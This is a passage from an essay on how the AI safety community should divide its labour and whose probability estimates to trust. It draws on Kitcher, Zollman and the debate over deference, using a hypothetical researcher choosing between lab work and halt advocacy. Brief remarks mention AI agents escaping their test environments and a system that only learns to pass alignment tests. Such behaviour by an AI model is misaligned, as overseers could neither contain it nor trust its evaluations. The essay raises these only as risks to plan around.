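He measured each method's chance of success by a function of the number of people using it. In the simplest version the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where *p* is the most that unlimited staff could achieve and *k* is how quickly the method responds to extra people. If the two methods can't both succeed and *N* chemists are available, the best number to put on the first method is

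n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and the chance of finding the structure is at most 40% with X-rays and 20% with model-building. The best division is 57 chemists on X-rays and 43 on model-building, which gives a 55% chance of finding the structure. If all 100 used X-rays, the chance would be 40%.

Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist gains by leaving a crowded method for one with fewer rivals. With the numbers above, the prize-seekers settle at 72 and 28 and have a 54% chance of success, nearly as good as the best division. When both methods respond very quickly to extra people, the prize-seekers divide in proportion to the methods' prospects, much as they would under the formula for logarithmic returns.

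A method might also need a critical mass. In Kitcher's second version, progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then levels off. If a method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, one person achieves about 0.3% of it, while ten achieve 26%. No chemist gains by switching alone, so everyone can stay with the more popular method. A laboratory head can break this deadlock by switching along with all their students.

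Halt advocacy may have such a threshold, because one campaigner can rarely change a government's policy, while a large campaign might. If so, Cotton-Barratt's one-by-one calculation fails even when everybody knows how many people work on each strategy. Each person correctly finds that they would add little, though 20 people moving together might add a lot. Funders and organisations can move people in groups, so they should consider what a whole team would achieve. A high threshold can also make it wrong to divide the community at all. If two strategies each need 60 people to have any chance and only 100 are available, both will fail under an even split.

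*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens regards this custom as a way of allocating researchers among projects, and shows that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. The result may depend on whether the first success is genuine. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens makes strong implicit assumptions about how reliably other scientists get the same result when they repeat the work.

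In these models, the community divides its labour so that somebody is using the method that works. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how diversity also helps people learn. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his simulations in terms of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random belief, uses the drug they prefer 1,000 times, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If all of them return to the old drug, they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover that it is better.

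Zollman found that groups settled sooner when every doctor saw everyone's results, but were right more often when each doctor heard from only two neighbours. In a well-connected group, one run of bad luck could put everyone off the better drug at once. He concluded that a community needs a temporary spread of opinion, which can come from limited communication or from members with extreme beliefs. If it has both, the group may disagree indefinitely and never settle on the truth.

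Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that the advantage of limited communication was easily lost. With ten doctors, it shrank to less than two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the sparsely connected group was right in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the sparsely connected group took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

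Zollman's historical example has weakened too. He blamed the wide acceptance of a 1954 study for the early abandonment of the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Medical papers from the decade before the study suggest that researchers had already given up on the theory.

The more general claim, that temporary diversity of opinion helps, has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it was true in all the models they discussed, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* attributes the success of many other techniques to such diversity. But people can get this benefit without ignoring good evidence if some of them keep testing the less promising option, or if they all agree to collect more data before dropping it.

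*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) examines the general claim behind these models, that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that a rational group can consist of irrational individuals. In its model, scientists in a network repeatedly choose among actions, such as testing one theory or another, and see their neighbours' results. No action is certain to succeed or fail, and no finite record of results can prove which is best.

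Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks defined four standards of rationality and proved that a group can be irrational even if each member is rational, and vice versa. For example, a researcher who only tests a favourite theory, or one that a colleague is already testing, could never discover alone that another theory was better. A group of such researchers with different favourites might find the best theory, because together they test them all. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues stress that the claim that individual and group rationality can differ is true under some standards and false under others.

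The 100-person example fits the thesis. When everyone ignores crowding and shares the same credence, the result is the worst in the table, although each person may have estimated the probabilities accurately. Ten people who are wildly overconfident about a halt would raise the score from 2.95 to 3.75. But once the others take account of crowding, this overconfidence adds nothing, because 100 people who all held the majority's view would still send 30 into advocacy.

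### When there may be no second attempt

The learning models suit AI strategy poorly. Zollman's doctors each treat 1,000 patients before they update, and they can return to a drug they gave up too soon. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues assume that each action's chance of success stays constant, whereas the prospects of a halt changed within a few months in 2026. Nobody can try 1,000 superintelligence treaties and count how many hold. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could correct the mistake of releasing a misaligned superintelligence either.

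People can still learn from smaller events, such as an agent escaping its test environment or a parliament holding hearings on superintelligence. These are weak signals, and AI safety is a fairly small field. Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited communication helped most under similar conditions, with few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. But it was also very slow, which could be disastrous in a race. A community with only a few years to work out which strategies are promising should probably share its evidence freely and deliberately keep some people on each plausible strategy.

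Kitcher's molecule example is a closer match to AI safety, since one successful method is enough and the chemists want the answer quickly. The lack of a second attempt can also strengthen the case for starting early on a neglected strategy. Geologists could wait decades for better evidence about continental drift, but if AI developers build a superintelligence in 2030, it will be too late to start the halt campaign or the genetics research that the community skipped in 2026.

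However, Kitcher assumes that the chemists can recognise a correct answer. A company might believe it had solved alignment when its system had only learned to pass the tests. This false success could be worse than an obvious failure, because the company would release the system. A strategy's weight should therefore depend on the chance that its apparent success is real. The chemists' methods also don't interfere with each other, whereas a safety team can speed up the race that advocates want to stop. A later section discusses such conflicts.

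Another of Kitcher's assumptions matters even more. In his model of choosing between two theories, a community that divides its labour can reach a later "time of reckoning" without an answer and simply be no better off than before. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the leading theory and its rival are true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the leading theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, and both theories get enough people, it has a chance *p* of settling the matter correctly, which is worth u₂. If it doesn't settle the matter, it gains and loses nothing. Dividing is better when

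p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the theories have chances of 55% and 45%, *p* is 50%, and u₂ is 80% of u₁. In units of u₁, dividing is then worth 0.4 and concentrating only 0.1. But if failing to settle the matter in time were as bad as backing the wrong theory, dividing would be worth 0.4 minus 0.5, or −0.1, and the community should concentrate. Even then, dividing would be better if *p* were 70%. The danger in dividing is that both efforts are half-finished at the deadline, which is most likely when each strategy needs a critical mass.

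Rewards may not correct the balance either. In Kitcher's account, a scientist might back an unpopular theory in the hope of being remembered as one of its first champions. Someone who correctly argues for a neglected way to prevent extinction can get that reward only if enough other people listen in time. AI companies also pay the largest salaries, which draws people towards lab roles whether or not the community needs more of them there.

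## Whose probabilities to use

Ruth can't pool the views of her whole community, but she knows what several researchers she respects think. Her independent impression is that alignment has a 10% chance of being solved in time, while they put it nearer 50%. She has to decide how far to move towards their estimate, and which number to use when she picks a job.

### The case for moving towards other people's views

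Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that people should move nearly all the way toward others' views, giving their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one tree. Adam still thinks the tree is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. A bystander who knows only that they are equally reliable should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, the bystander would make smaller errors this way than by always siding with Adam or always siding with Beatrice. Adam knows everything the bystander knows, so he has no good reason to stay at 80% because the judgement is his.

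Philosophers call this conciliationism, or the equal weight view. Opponents of the view, called "steadfast", hold that Adam may keep his opinion after learning that Beatrice disagrees. If Adam gave his own opinion extra weight because he has looked closely at the leaves and the bystander has not, he would be counting the leaves twice, since his 80% already includes what he made of them.

Lewis would defer to someone who knows far more instead of splitting the difference, just as someone with a sundial should take the time from an atomic clock. After eight years of training language models, Ruth is probably a peer of her colleagues on alignment. She knows far less about whether governments could agree to a halt than people who have negotiated treaties or worked for ministers, so on that question she should move her probability much further towards theirs.

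Larger groups strengthen the argument. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has a typical error about a third as large as a single guess, and the average of 100 has an error a tenth as large. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 100 people are only as informative as two independent ones, and even at 0.1, only as informative as about nine. People in AI safety read many of the same books and forums, so their agreement is probably much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

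Averaging can also be the wrong way to combine two opinions. Lewis cites a puzzle from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two people each see one of two tossed coins. Both coins are heads, so each person reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Either would have reported zero after seeing a tail, so once they hear each other's reports, they can be certain that both coins are heads. The average of their reports is still 50%. Ruth therefore needs to know whether her colleagues have seen different evidence from hers or have interpreted the same evidence differently.

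The method of averaging matters too when opinions are far apart. Someone who treats Greenblatt's 45% and the superforecasters' 0.38% as answers to the same question gets about 23% by averaging the probabilities and about 5% by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't knowingly disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, provided that each knows the other does this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Real people don't meet these conditions, but the theorem is a reason to ask where a disagreement came from. *Ingroup deference*, an essay about when members of the effective altruism community should trust one another, bases a rule on the theorem. If a community began with ordinary beliefs and changed them after doing research, its members have some reason to trust the result. If its beliefs were unusual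 from the start, its members should move their beliefs back towards everyone else's. The AI safety community includes both people who were persuaded by the arguments and people who joined because they were already worried.

Most philosophers who have studied disagreement reject conciliationism, so a consistent conciliationist should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis responds by exempting rules about modesty from modesty, and admits that this is inelegant. Many philosophers go further and think it incoherent for people to doubt their own standards of reasoning at all, but Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that such doubt is permissible when people of limited ability work together, as jurors do.

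### When the crowd may be wrong

In *Inadequacy and modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky objected that the right amount of deference depends on how the crowd reached its opinion. He readily defers to stock prices because thousands of well-paid people look for errors in them, anyone who finds one can profit by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price. Investors also learn quickly when they are wrong.

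After reading economists' blog posts about the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky believed that it was creating far too little money. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside could correct the policy or make money from knowing better, so a serious mistake could last for years. Less than a month after a friend challenged him on this, the bank changed course under a new governor and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been trending downwards, then grew by 2.3%.

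One country's growth after one policy change is weak evidence. Yudkowsky was also siding with prominent economists, including Nobel laureates, rather than opposing the whole profession. He admits that he was badly wrong in another case, when he endorsed an unorthodox theory of obesity.

His test is still useful, and opinion about AI strategy does badly on it. Nobody makes money by showing that a community has too few halt advocates, and the final result may come only once, too late to act on. So Ruth shouldn't assume that a neglected strategy is poor because clever people have passed it over. But she lacks the same feedback they do, so her own errors have also gone uncorrected.

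In the discussion that followed *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis replied that Yudkowsky's position holds only if experts often do badly enough for a careful outsider to beat them and the outsider can tell when this is so. Lewis mainly doubts that outsiders can tell. He says the best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than right. He gives no tally, so readers can only weigh his impression against Yudkowsky's.

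Lewis concedes that it can be hard to know which experts to follow. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Forecasters, machine-learning engineers and diplomats each know about a different part of AI strategy, and Ruth has to understand something about a question to decide which of them to trust on it.

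### What a borrowed opinion leaves out

A probability taken from someone else can be hard to use even if it is accurate. Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022) explains that someone who adopts a conclusion without the reasoning behind it can't work out what to do next, or how much to change their mind when new evidence arrives.

Suppose Ruth adopts her colleagues' 50% estimate, then learns that an AI agent has escaped its test environment. If they were optimistic because they trusted their monitoring, she should lower the estimate a lot. If they were counting on human-level AI researchers to do most of the safety work later, a single escape might matter less. She doesn't know their reasons, so she can't tell how much to change the estimate. The number also won't help her decide whether to build monitors or study a model's internal workings.

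Deferring can also make people less curious, because new information seems pointless to someone who will adopt the expert's answer anyway. Benson-Tilsen adds that people copy beliefs nobody holds, because they infer what someone thinks from that person's actions or public relations statements. A student might see Ruth, an experienced researcher, on a safety team and conclude that she expects alignment to succeed, when she gives it a one in ten chance and took the job because she was good at it.

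These effects grow when people decide whom to trust by looking at whom everyone else trusts, and the leader's mistakes then become the group's. Many errors cancel out when 50 people misjudge a strategy for different reasons, but not when they all copy one person.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) describes working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, in 2016. When people asked why, he explained how it might help with controlling AI. He now wishes he had told them that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from AI. But he believes so many people followed Yudkowsky's lead that they put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build the technology.

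This fits the rough headcounts for technical safety and halt advocacy, but it doesn't prove that deference caused the imbalance. Mathematicians and programmers might have preferred technical research anyway, and a halt probably looked even less attainable in 2016. Benson-Tilsen also promotes enhancement research, which would benefit if fewer people deferred to the majority. He suspects that many people oppose it mainly because others do, then make up reasons that they abandon when challenged.

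In a reply to *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, doubted that people should have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Dai listed mistakes by Yudkowsky that he had thought obvious at the time and had argued against. In Dai's account, Yudkowsky hoped to win by building a safe AI first but worried too little that others would copy the attempt, thought a small team could outpace everyone else while also solving the safety problems, and wrote so confidently that readers deferred too much. Dai suggested that people mistook Yudkowsky's skill at explaining the background to the problem for skill at choosing a direction. He argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions first.

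Benson-Tilsen answered that settling even one of them could take a career, so a student who is just starting can't settle them all. He agreed that people had deferred too much, and said he had told dozens of newcomers so. His question was how to limit the damage from the deference that will happen anyway. Ruth can accept both points. She will have to borrow most of her opinions, but her choice among three strategies could take up decades of her life, so it deserves more of her own investigation than almost any other question.

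Yudkowsky had begun to say that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

His evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself with little computing power. Developers have since needed enormous amounts of computing power for their strongest systems.

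Garfinkel says he chose unflattering examples, and he gave even odds that he would later want to correct something in the post. His examples are good evidence that Yudkowsky has been overconfident, but they can't show whether other people thinking about AI in those years did any better. At the time, before the agent escapes of 2026, Garfinkel estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

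In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who proposes new ideas will have a mixed record, because cautious people make few claims that could turn out to be wrong. He thinks people should defer to others mostly when deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that precise credences matter much less. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, objected that credences can greatly change decisions. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value.

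Ruth needs ideas to draw up a shortlist of jobs and probabilities to compare them. She can learn from Yudkowsky that a halt might be necessary, and add it to her list, without adopting his near-certainty that everyone will otherwise die.

### How two opinions come to look like a hundred

Deference can distort a group's view even if everyone averages carefully. Suppose Beatrice moves to 60%, as Lewis recommends, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, asks them both, averages the three numbers and gets 60%, but the average of their independent impressions is 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's answer came from Adam.

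The error can become much larger when people see what others choose but not why. Suppose 100 newcomers choose, one after another, between lab roles and halt advocacy, and one of the two is the better choice for all of them. Each newcomer's independent impression is right 70% of the time. Newcomers can see which jobs earlier people took, and they follow their own impression when they find the evidence evenly balanced.

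The first two newcomers both favour lab roles and take them. The third favours advocacy, but sees that two people have chosen labs, concludes that they are more likely to be right, and takes a lab role too. The fourth realises that the third would have done this whatever their own impression was, so the third's choice adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, with two opinions to weigh against their own, and also joins a lab, as does everyone after that.

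All 100 people are in labs because of the impressions of only two of them, and two impressions of this quality justify about 84% confidence. A visitor will still think that the 100 overwhelmingly agree. Even if 70 of the other 98 privately favoured advocacy, nobody would find out.

Everyone in this example reasoned sensibly, since the third person was more likely to be right by following the first two. But a community that chooses this way ends up with the worse strategy about 16% of the time. If the same 100 people had voted on their independent impressions, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

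A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* found a similar conflict in unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. Each person announced a guess that combined their own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more people deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Yet individuals were most accurate when the average made up about 78% of each guess. In a crowd that deferred less than this, a person could do better by just copying the average, but this would add nothing to what the crowd knew. The reader warned that these results depend on the model's assumptions.

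### Keeping two numbers

Lewis and Benson-Tilsen give much the same advice, which is to keep both numbers and tell people which one they are hearing. Ruth would say that she gives alignment 10% based on the arguments alone and 30% after listening to her colleagues. Other people could then average her 10% with their own impressions without counting her colleagues twice. Lewis notes that the all-things-considered view is usually more accurate but less useful to publish.

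Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) recommends making borrowed opinions easier to trace. People should say when they are deferring, to whom, and what would make them stop trusting that person. If a newcomer says that they expect AI soon mainly because Kokotajlo does, a critic can argue with Kokotajlo directly. If three newcomers all name him, a listener knows that they have heard one opinion rather than three. Benson-Tilsen wants people to treat open deference as respectable, because otherwise those who defer will pretend to have reasons of their own.

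The 100 newcomers would have done much better if they had reported their impressions. The first few might still have followed one another into lab roles, but later arrivals could have counted people's impressions instead of their jobs. Once 25 people had reported, the majority impression would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

Outside the example, people's impressions aren't independent. If everyone formed theirs by reading Yudkowsky, reporting them separately still gives his view far too much weight. Ruth may also be unable to work out what she would have thought without eight years of conversations with colleagues. Some people will be embarrassed to admit that they are deferring, and others may have employers who expect them to believe in the plan. Still, saying where an opinion came from takes one sentence, so the habit is worth having even if it only partly works.

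The independent impression can also guide what a person investigates. Lewis thinks a person can build a case against the experts while accepting that they are probably right, because the whole community gains if a few such efforts succeed. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories in the hope of improving the consensus but thinks a dictator should follow the consensus on policy. Lewis admits many people may find this attitude hard to maintain.

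A reader of *Dangers of deference* suggested that researchers rely on other people's judgement about what to examine, but keep their own estimates until they have examined it. For Ruth, the gap between 10% and 50% is a good place to start. She could ask her colleagues what they expect to happen between now and a solution, and work out which step she thinks will fail.

### Which number should decide the job

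Ruth should normally choose her job by her all-things-considered view. If her colleagues' opinions are evidence about whether alignment is solvable, they are also evidence about whether a lab role would do any good. She would be ignoring that evidence if she used her impression alone.

But she has to be careful about whose opinions she collects. People who join safety teams probably think alignment is more tractable than most people do, and people who join campaigns probably think a halt is more attainable. Garfinkel suspects a similar bias among everyone who studies AI risk, since the people most inclined to think the danger is great may be the ones who take up the subject.

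Suppose a lab researcher assigns a 50% probability to alignment and 5% to an attainable halt, while a campaigner assigns them 6% and 40%. Ruth trusts each of them as much as herself. Judging by the structured interviews, she is 1.75 times as good at safety research as at advocacy. The last column shows how many times more leverage advocacy would need to be the better choice for her.

| Whose views Ruth averages | Alignment solvable | Halt attainable | Leverage advocacy needs |
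|---|---|---|---|
| Her own only | 10% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Hers and the lab researcher's | 30% | 10% | 5.3 |
| All three | 22% | 20% | 1.9 |

If she thinks advocacy has 1.5 times the leverage of lab work, she should campaign if she goes by her own impression, but take the lab role if she goes by either average. If she thinks it has three times the leverage, she should take the lab role only if she goes by the average that leaves out the campaigner. So her choice can depend on whom she asks as much as on whether she defers at all.

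She should also combine whole estimates rather than their parts. A reader of *Ingroup deference* gave the example of a plan whose author thinks it has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the chances (50%) and the payoffs ($550) separately, then multiplying them, values the plan at $275. But the author's whole estimate is $900 and the experts' is $10, and averaging those gives $455.

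The reader concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered credences to make decisions. The essay's author disagreed, and that conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The $455 is itself an all-things-considered estimate. It is higher than the estimate from averaging credences and leverages separately because, if the plan works, the optimistic view of its payoff is probably right too, and separate averages ignore that connection. Ruth should therefore ask the campaigner for both a credence and a leverage, multiply them, and then average the result with her own.

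A community's need for a variety of strategies doesn't usually change which probabilities each person should use. People with the same probabilities can still choose different strategies if they consider how many others are working on each one, so nobody needs an unusual belief to choose a neglected strategy.

Sometimes Ruth won't know how many people work on each strategy, or how many others are about to switch. People in her position could each follow their independent impressions, which might spread them roughly across the strategies, since impressions usually differ more than all-things-considered views do. But this would also lead some people to do work that the evidence as a whole counts against, and it wouldn't spread them out if their impressions all came from the same few writers.

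Ruth has more reason to act on her own impression when the work is exploratory. If she thinks statistical genetics could help far more than her colleagues believe, she could spend six months on a small project to find out. Even if her all-things-considered view is that the project will probably fail, the chance of a result that redirects many people besides her may be enough to justify it. She would need much better odds to spend ten years in the field.

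## Whether a job changes what its holder believes

Ruth made her estimates of 10% and 30% before taking any of the jobs. If she joins the safety team, she will work every day with people who hope to solve alignment, at a company whose plans depend on it, and she will want to feel that her work is worthwhile. In three years she may give alignment 40% and be unable to say what changed her mind.

One objection to choosing a job by fit or by the community's needs is that the job can change what its holder believes. Someone who chooses this way may not fully believe in the plan behind the job, and their beliefs may slowly move towards those their colleagues and managers welcome. When the community next works out where it needs people, it consults those who know each strategy best, usually the people working on it. Their answers now partly reflect their jobs, so the community sends more people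 into the same work. Someone who chose by their own probabilities already believed in the plan, so their beliefs are likely to change less.

The damage to the portfolio depends on how far people's weights drift and where they start. Suppose a community would give lab work a weight of 60% and halt advocacy 40% if jobs didn't affect beliefs, and it divides its people to match. Working in a lab then moves a person's weights ten points towards lab work, and working in advocacy moves them ten points the other way. If the community keeps averaging everyone's weights and moving people to match, it settles with 62.5% in labs. With a drift of 20 points, it settles at 67% and loses the equivalent of about one person in 100 under logarithmic crowding.

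Drift distorts the average more when one group is much larger than the other. With 620 people in technical safety and 45 in halt advocacy, a 20-point drift by each group toward its own strategy would raise the average weight on lab work from 60% to 77%, because the lab side has far more people. The community would still see that it had too few advocates, but it would move about 106 people into advocacy instead of 221.

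### People who left and people who stayed

Bengio told lab employees in his October letter that he had fallen into motivated reasoning himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He stopped believing this after ChatGPT came out and he saw that such systems were much closer than he had assumed. Bengio spent most of those years at a university, so people can evidently become this attached to their research without working for an AI company.

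In his letter, Yoshua Bengio asks employees who put safety first to leave, but says he isn't judging those who stay. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in their leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter invites readers to join efforts like his.

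Coxon described a different state of mind among his former colleagues, an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in a remark to TIME that Bengio quotes. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, so speaking freely cost him money, though he could still have misread his colleagues.

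The job may have changed whether the people Coxon described thought anybody could stop the race, but they had not talked themselves into thinking AI was safe. A change in how stoppable the race seems can affect a choice of job as much as optimism about safety does, because the break-even ratio depends on both credences. The table shows what Ruth would choose if either credence drifted, or if both did. As before, she is 1.75 times as good at safety research as at advocacy.

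| Ruth's state of mind | Alignment solvable | Halt attainable | Leverage advocacy needs, relative to lab work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before taking the job | 10% | 15% | 1.2 |
| More hopeful about alignment | 20% | 15% | 2.3 |
| Fatalistic about a halt | 10% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Both | 20% | 5% | 7 |

If she thought at the start that advocacy had twice the leverage of lab work, she should have become an advocate. A ten-point drift in her answer to either question would be enough to keep her in the lab.

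The most detailed account of drift comes from Zarkesh (2026), a researcher who joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* argues that the company justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead. This gives employees a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, since the better they think of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend their own acceleration. Zarkesh felt this pressure too, having been proud of the work and finding it unsettling to consider that it might have made the world worse. Colleagues shared the same biases, which made them harder to notice. Zarkesh had compared the company's culture to a hive mind while still working there, but did not appreciate the extent of the motivated reasoning until after leaving.

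Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. People who resign also have beliefs to protect. Zarkesh spent the three months after resigning in hundreds of conversations with outsiders and became more convinced of the reservations that had led to that decision. One would expect this if the reservations were right, but also if someone who had just given up a good job needed to believe it was for a good reason.

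Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's announcement became news, and his account is evidence that people who work at an AI company don't simply drift towards optimism. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his colleagues there are terrified by the risks of what they are building. They feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton does not say the job distorted his own views. He left for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, mainly because he thinks governments won't restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what the companies have built.

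Some of those who stayed have been just as blunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was Benton's manager, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, by the count in Huamani (2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). At OpenAI, Pachocki called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules (Fortune, 2026). Axios' sources said that by late November many employees at both companies no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release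 (relayed in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

An employee whose beliefs had drifted to suit the company would hardly have volunteered that it had no plan. But nearly all these statements are about how dangerous AI is. Zarkesh reports drifting on the separate questions of whether Anthropic is trying its best and whether a rival in the lead would be worse. Hubinger may well be right about those, since he has worked on alignment for almost a decade and sees how the company makes decisions. However, an outsider can't check his answers, and he has more reason to want them to be true than to want the chance of extinction to be 10%.

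The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote down his views just before he moved from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put a double-digit probability on AI destroying humanity's future and thought no company had an adequate plan. He expected to be more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee. He recognised that the company might be an echo chamber, but declined to promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions, because he had no strong reason to distrust in advance whatever he might conclude there.

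That reply deserves weight because insiders test models that nobody else has seen, and if their beliefs never changed, they would be ignoring the best evidence available. Ruth's move from 10% to 40% could be drift, or she could have watched a new method work, and no one could tell which from the numbers alone.

### Hopeful people may join, and worried people may leave

Lab researchers' beliefs can also differ from everyone else's without anyone changing their mind, because hopeful people are more likely to apply to labs.

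Psychologists made a similar mistake for decades in experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more. A participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that they rated about equally, and rates them all again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one down. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, drew attention to a serious flaw in this method that Chen and Risen had pointed out. Ratings are imprecise, so a participant who gave two items the same score may have slightly preferred one of them all along. The choice reveals that preference and the later ratings reflect it, so the participant's preference appears to have changed even if it hasn't.

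Taking a lab job is much like making the choice in that experiment. If two students both put the chance that alignment succeeds at about 30%, and one of them applies to a safety team, she was probably already the more hopeful of the two. A researcher who interviews them five years later could easily attribute that difference to the job.

Resignations have the same effect. In a safety department of 100 people, half might put the chance of solving alignment at 60% and half at 20%, for an average of 40%. If 25 of the pessimists resign, the average among those left rises to 47%, although nobody has become more hopeful. Bengio's appeal could have this result if mainly the most worried employees follow it.

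AI company leaders' beliefs about the danger seem mostly to predate their jobs. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the leaders who now warn of catastrophe were doing so before they ran AI companies, and that many started before they had any job in the field. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. So a lab salary isn't needed to explain why people at labs think AI is dangerous. But these leaders can't have had a settled view of their own company's record before the company existed, so his argument doesn't rule out that their jobs have changed that view.

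Outsiders may also wrongly assume that a safety researcher is optimistic, as a student might on seeing Ruth on a safety team. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński describe many people who joined labs to work on safety, consider the race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They urge these people to say so publicly.

If hopeful people are more likely to join, each still gives an honest estimate, and the community can correct its average by also asking people who never applied. Ruth would then have no reason to doubt her own judgement. If the job itself changes beliefs, asking more widely still helps the community, but Ruth can't rely on her own estimates when she decides whether to stay.

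### Experiments that assign people a side

Ruling out selection requires assigning roles at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studies international debating competitions, where organisers already assign debaters by lot to argue for or against each motion. After debaters had learned their side, the researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accurate answers.

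The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in its case. The shift happened before the debate began, so preparing the argument was enough to cause it. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also found that debaters became more willing to donate to causes on their side. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the payment for accuracy was raised tenfold, which suggests that the debaters believed their answers.

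These were experienced debaters who regularly argue both sides, and their role ended the same day. The effect could be larger for a lab researcher, who keeps her role for years and builds friendships and a reputation on it. But it could also be smaller, because she spends most of her time on experiments that can prove her wrong. So the study is good evidence that a role can change beliefs about facts, but Ruth can't tell from it whether to expect a drift of two points or 20.

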